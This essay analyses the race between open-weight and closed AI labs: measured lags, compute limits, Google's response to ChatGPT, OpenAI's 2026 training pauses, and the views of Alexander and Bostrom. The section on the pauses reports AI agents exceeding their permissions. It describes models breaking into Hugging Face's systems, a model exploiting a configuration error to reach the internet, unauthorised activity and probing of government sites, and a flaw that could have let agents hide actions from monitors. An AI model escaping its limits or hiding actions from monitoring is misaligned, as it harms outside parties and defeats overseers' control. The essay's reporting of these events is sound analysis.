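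R1 is also evidence that secrecy does not hold rivals back for long. DeepSeek matched o1, a reasoning model whose training method OpenAI had not explained and whose full reasoning it hid from users. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. Whichever helped DeepSeek more, OpenAI no longer had the technique to itself, even though it had not published it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release, which equals the time since OpenAI launched the first version of o1.

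### How far open models lag

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, and the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

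Others have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single index of capability and averages the lag over time. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

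| What was compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General ability, 4 November 2026 (Raschka) | 64 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
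| Tests with private questions (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Raschka's two figures describe the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights were released and fell another day behind every day until a better model replaced it. Averages over time are therefore longer than lags at release. The difference between public and private tests suggests that some open models do well on familiar questions without being as capable in general. If so, the shorter figures understate how far behind those models are. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points.

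There is no clear sign that the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up within a year. But an earlier estimate from Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, and compared with that estimate, the lag has grown slightly.

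The critics, though, worried mostly about the leader's lead over the next developer, which is usually another closed company. In Epoch AI's data, four closed models that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic released between 19 February and 16 April 2026 all scored between 155 and 157. Kimi K2.6, the best open model, came out four days after the last of them and scored 152. The closed companies were therefore closer to one another than to the best open model, years after they had stopped explaining how they trained their systems.

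That counts against the idea that publication is what keeps leads short today. The companies still all rely on research from the years when they published, above all the transformer. But they also hire one another's staff, buy many of the same chips and can study one another's products, and they would keep doing so even if nobody released another paper or model.

### What computing power limits

In 2015 Neil Lawrence expected a shortage of data and computers to keep outsiders from making much use of published algorithms. He was partly right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 7 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, some eleven times the roughly 6 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, since OpenAI has not published one. Yet less than six months after GPT-5 came out, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 to GPT-5's 150.

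A follower can evidently match a recent model with a fraction of the computing power. It knows the goal is achievable, it can use methods others have published since, and it may be able to train on a stronger model's answers. Overtaking the leader is much harder, because a company with similar methods and eleven times the computing power will normally stay in front. The newsletter Interconnects gives another reason for open models' "perpetual catch-up": the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

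Computing power also limits who can use a model after downloading it. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte processors, while OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model needs only one. A company or a well-funded criminal group can rent fourteen, but a hobbyist cannot run the model at home.

### ChatGPT and the scramble at Google

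ChatGPT may have done more to speed up the race than any paper or set of weights. OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022 for anyone to use, but didn't make the model available to download. By one estimate, it had 100 million users within two months. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned several teams to work on AI products. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis.

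Google had little to learn from ChatGPT about the technology. It had invented the transformer, and in 2021 it had announced its own conversational system, LaMDA, which it did not release widely. OpenAI's account of how to build GPT-3 had been public for two and a half years without causing comparable alarm. Google became alarmed in late 2022 because it saw how many people wanted such a product and realized that a competitor might use it to take over web search.

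The scramble also affected how careful Google was. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its reviews. Bloomberg reported in April that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

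Meanwhile, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic had waited to avoid advancing the field, and it had less reason to wait after OpenAI had advanced it.

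These two cases are better evidence than anything that followed an open release for the last step of the critics' argument, that a race makes companies less careful. Google accepted more risk because a rival seemed about to overtake it, and Anthropic stopped holding back because others had caught up. But the rival's product was closed, so a race can evidently have this effect even without open sharing.

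Growing competition also made AI companies less open. According to The Washington Post, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told his staff in February 2023 that they could publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products. Concluding from the years after 2022 alone that secrecy causes races would be as hasty as blaming the whole race on the transformer paper.

Open releases can also speed up the race. When the open-weight model R1 came out, Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. It is unclear how much R1's openness mattered, since a cheap closed model of the same quality from an unexpected competitor might also have alarmed OpenAI.

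### Whether founding OpenAI began the race

In early 2023 Scott Alexander wrote about *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement in which OpenAI promised to become more cautious as its systems approached general intelligence. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to follow all of environmentalists' recommendations once climate change becomes a real threat. He welcomed the promises but wondered whether there would be a single, easily noticed moment when the threat began, and what the company would do until then.

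Alexander was much harsher about OpenAI's history. He wrote that people who worked on alignment in the early 2010s had above all wanted to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, and they planned to let it proceed slowly and get everything right. In his account, Musk destroyed that plan by founding OpenAI, and the people who stayed after he left did nearly everything they could to challenge others to a race. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if they were right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty.

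OpenAI's defenders said that a careful laboratory could use its lead to make AI safer later. Alexander replied that no lead had lasted. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. In his view, this work had "just moved everyone forward together".

In 2015 he objected to what OpenAI planned to give away, but by 2023 he was objecting to its existence and its speed. OpenAI had not released the weights of the products he complained about. His examples are evidence that leads are short, but they don't show that openness is the reason.

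The charge is plausible for commercial chatbots, because Google had a similar system and was in no hurry to release it. It is less convincing for research, because Google, Facebook and Baidu were already competing for the same few researchers in 2015, and Google went on building larger models for its own reasons. DeepMind's slow and careful plan also depended on Google, its owner, staying patient and on nobody else with money taking an interest for decades.

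New laboratories have kept appearing because people at the existing ones distrusted their leaders or colleagues. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI out of fear of Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each had to raise money, and most had to sell something to justify it. The critics of 2015 overlooked how openness could help a new laboratory get started. OpenAI's promise to publish helped it hire researchers whom Google and Facebook could have paid far more. The promise may therefore have intensified the race by creating a second leading laboratory, whether or not anyone used what OpenAI published.

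### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its training for safety reasons. It announced the first stop on 18 August, a few weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. It had also concluded on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level, and the company had never before paused for such a reason.

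OpenAI paused training a second time after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause covered its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and barred the models from the internet. During the pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

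OpenAI stopped even though it had no comfortable lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had set a new record on Raschka's index 19 days before the second pause began. Bostrom had feared that a developer with a short lead would be unable to stop. The simplest version of that fear, in which close competition leaves no room for caution, is wrong in this case.

But the laboratory in Bostrom's example needed six months, and OpenAI paused for eleven days. A company three months ahead of its rivals, or even level with them, can pause for that long without losing the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a short lead also allows some safety, though less than a long one. A better test would be whether OpenAI continued a pause while a competitor visibly moved ahead, a choice it has not faced in public.

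The precautions were also a fairly small burden. OpenAI wrote that they had caused great cost and delay, but estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. That is far less than the overhead in Bostrom's example, where a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A company that needs 20 percent more computing power than a careless rival can stay competitive with a small advantage in hardware.

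OpenAI had reasons to pause that had little to do with its lead. Its models had harmed an outside company, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Lawmakers were pressing the laboratories to slow down. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to keep capacity for existing ones. Processors not training a model can serve customers, so a pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have when demand was lower, though nothing indicates that this was the motive.

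The length of a pause also isn't a good measure of how much it improved safety. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

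OpenAI's leaders seem to share part of Bostrom's worry. Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui's article warned that agreement could be difficult. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and to seek international agreement on when development should "slow or stop". OpenAI would have less need of such agreements if it thought it could stop alone for as long as necessary. It expects to stop again anyway, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

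The gap between open and closed models limits how long even a joint pause by the closed laboratories could last. If every closed laboratory stopped tomorrow and open developers carried on, open models would catch up in perhaps three to ten months, judging by the measured lags. It might take longer, because open developers would have no new closed models to imitate. Eventually, either the open developers would have to join the pause or the closed laboratories would have to end it.

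### Why Alexander became neutral

In August 2026, a month after the technology companies' letter supporting open weights, Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Once one of the best-known opponents of OpenAI's original plan, he now called himself neutral. He thought open weights probably could not last, but he was happy to wait for this to become clear rather than campaign for a ban.

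He said that he and others had objected to the plan because they "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone who obtained an advanced AI could run their own frontier laboratory and improve the AI as fast as its inventors could. Instead, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, which he found much less frightening.

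This is a fair description of his 2015 essay, in which Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and overtakes Dr. Good. It is less fair to everyone else in the debate, since Lawrence and Hibbard had both pointed out at the time that published algorithms would be of little use without data and large computers. It also goes a little too far in the other direction, since Alexander notes that anyone can retrain an open model to hack, and Moonshot improved on DeepSeek's design. But the people who can build something more dangerous than what they download are now limited to dozens of well-funded organisations at most, rather than every clever programmer. This matters a great deal because the argument depended on the most careless person in the world.

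Alexander also gave two reasons not to fear that an open model will take over the world. First, nobody yet knows how to align AI, so the large companies have not achieved a safety that hobbyists could undo. Second, if the companies did learn to align their models, those models would be about six months ahead of the open ones. The aligned AIs could use that time to warn people, prepare defences and plan, and would still be stronger than the open models afterwards.

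He was more troubled by misuse. AI could already hack effectively, and he took seriously the fear that it would help terrorists make biological weapons. He still favored waiting to restrict it, because he thought the public hates to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly, or even too strongly, once a small one has happened. He argued that people who want restrictions should therefore act in advance only where the first warning would come too late. This would be true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. With hacking, he expected criminals to do billions of dollars of damage and governments to then step in long before the internet collapsed.

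He applied the same reasoning to biological weapons and also cited the poor record of past attackers. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-government biological attacks is zero. He wrote that AI will make these attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He expected a government to panic and ban everything at that point.

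Alexander himself said the main weakness was that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attack between the first stage and the last. Some invented numbers illustrate the risk. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months and there is on average one serious attempt a year, the chance of no attempt in those three years is about 5 percent. If each takes two months, the period shrinks to a year and a half and the chance rises to 22 percent. Alexander thought AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would lower these chances. He also thought hacking alone would get people's attention.

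A ban after the first attack would also leave people with every model they had already downloaded. That would be tolerable if those models were only slightly dangerous, as Alexander expected, but not if governments took a year to act and the models had become much more capable in the meantime.

His neutrality is partly tactical. The supporters of open weights are powerful and certain that they are right, and he thought that fighting them would use up all of the safety movement's political influence and still fail. But he thought they had a point. If AI becomes central to everyone's life, an open model is the only kind that a user can really own, and without such models people could end up as "corporate serfs", dependent on whatever a few companies allow. Since little would be lost by finding out whether open weights can be defended safely, he wanted to let their supporters try, though he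 acknowledged that this could end up destroying the world.

### Testing the six months

Alexander wrote that the best closed models had been about six months ahead of open ones for several years and would probably stay that far ahead. Six months is a reasonable round figure, but it is somewhat high for general ability, where Epoch AI finds a gap of four months and Raschka found one of only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. For hacking, which Alexander considered the most immediate danger, Barry's figure of six to seven months is close to his. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so they may learn of a new danger earlier than these comparisons suggest, but the public does not learn of it any earlier.

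It is less certain that the gap will last. On Mozilla's data, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. If progress became twice as fast and that ratio stayed the same, the lag would shrink to 2.2 months, and people would have half as long to prepare. Some preparations, such as testing and producing a vaccine, are harder to speed up than software.

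The argument also depends on the leading laboratories having aligned their models, which Alexander says nobody can yet do. If they haven't, a longer gap gives people more time to protect themselves against open models but not against the closed ones. Six months of warning is therefore less useful to people who don't trust the company giving it.

### Bostrom on ownership and timing

Bostrom's recent work is more about who owns AI companies than about publishing code. In 2025 he proposed letting people everywhere buy shares in the companies developing AGI. These companies would have stricter corporate governance than ordinary ones and work within rules set by a government, with international agreements added where possible. He called this "basically the status quo", or rather a model that the status quo imperfectly resembles. In his preface for LessWrong readers, he wrote that he did not hold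 the proposal with great conviction and wanted it to be available for comparison with a state-run project or a new international body.

Selling shares does not help any competitor catch up with the leader, so the plan avoids the harm Bostrom feared from publishing science and code. It does less for people who have no savings to invest, unless their governments buy shares for them. Small shareholders also have little influence over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They would receive some of the profits but, like OpenAI's customers, would still depend on the company's directors for everything else.

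Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence changes how much weight to give the critics' complaint that sharing brings AI forward. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) sums up the paper's advice as "Swift to Harbor, Slow to Berth" and calls it a marked change from the precautionary tone of *Superintelligence*. The paper considers the interests of people alive today, who could even benefit from early openness that speeds up research. Openness would do harm late in development, if it left the leading developer too little time to pause.
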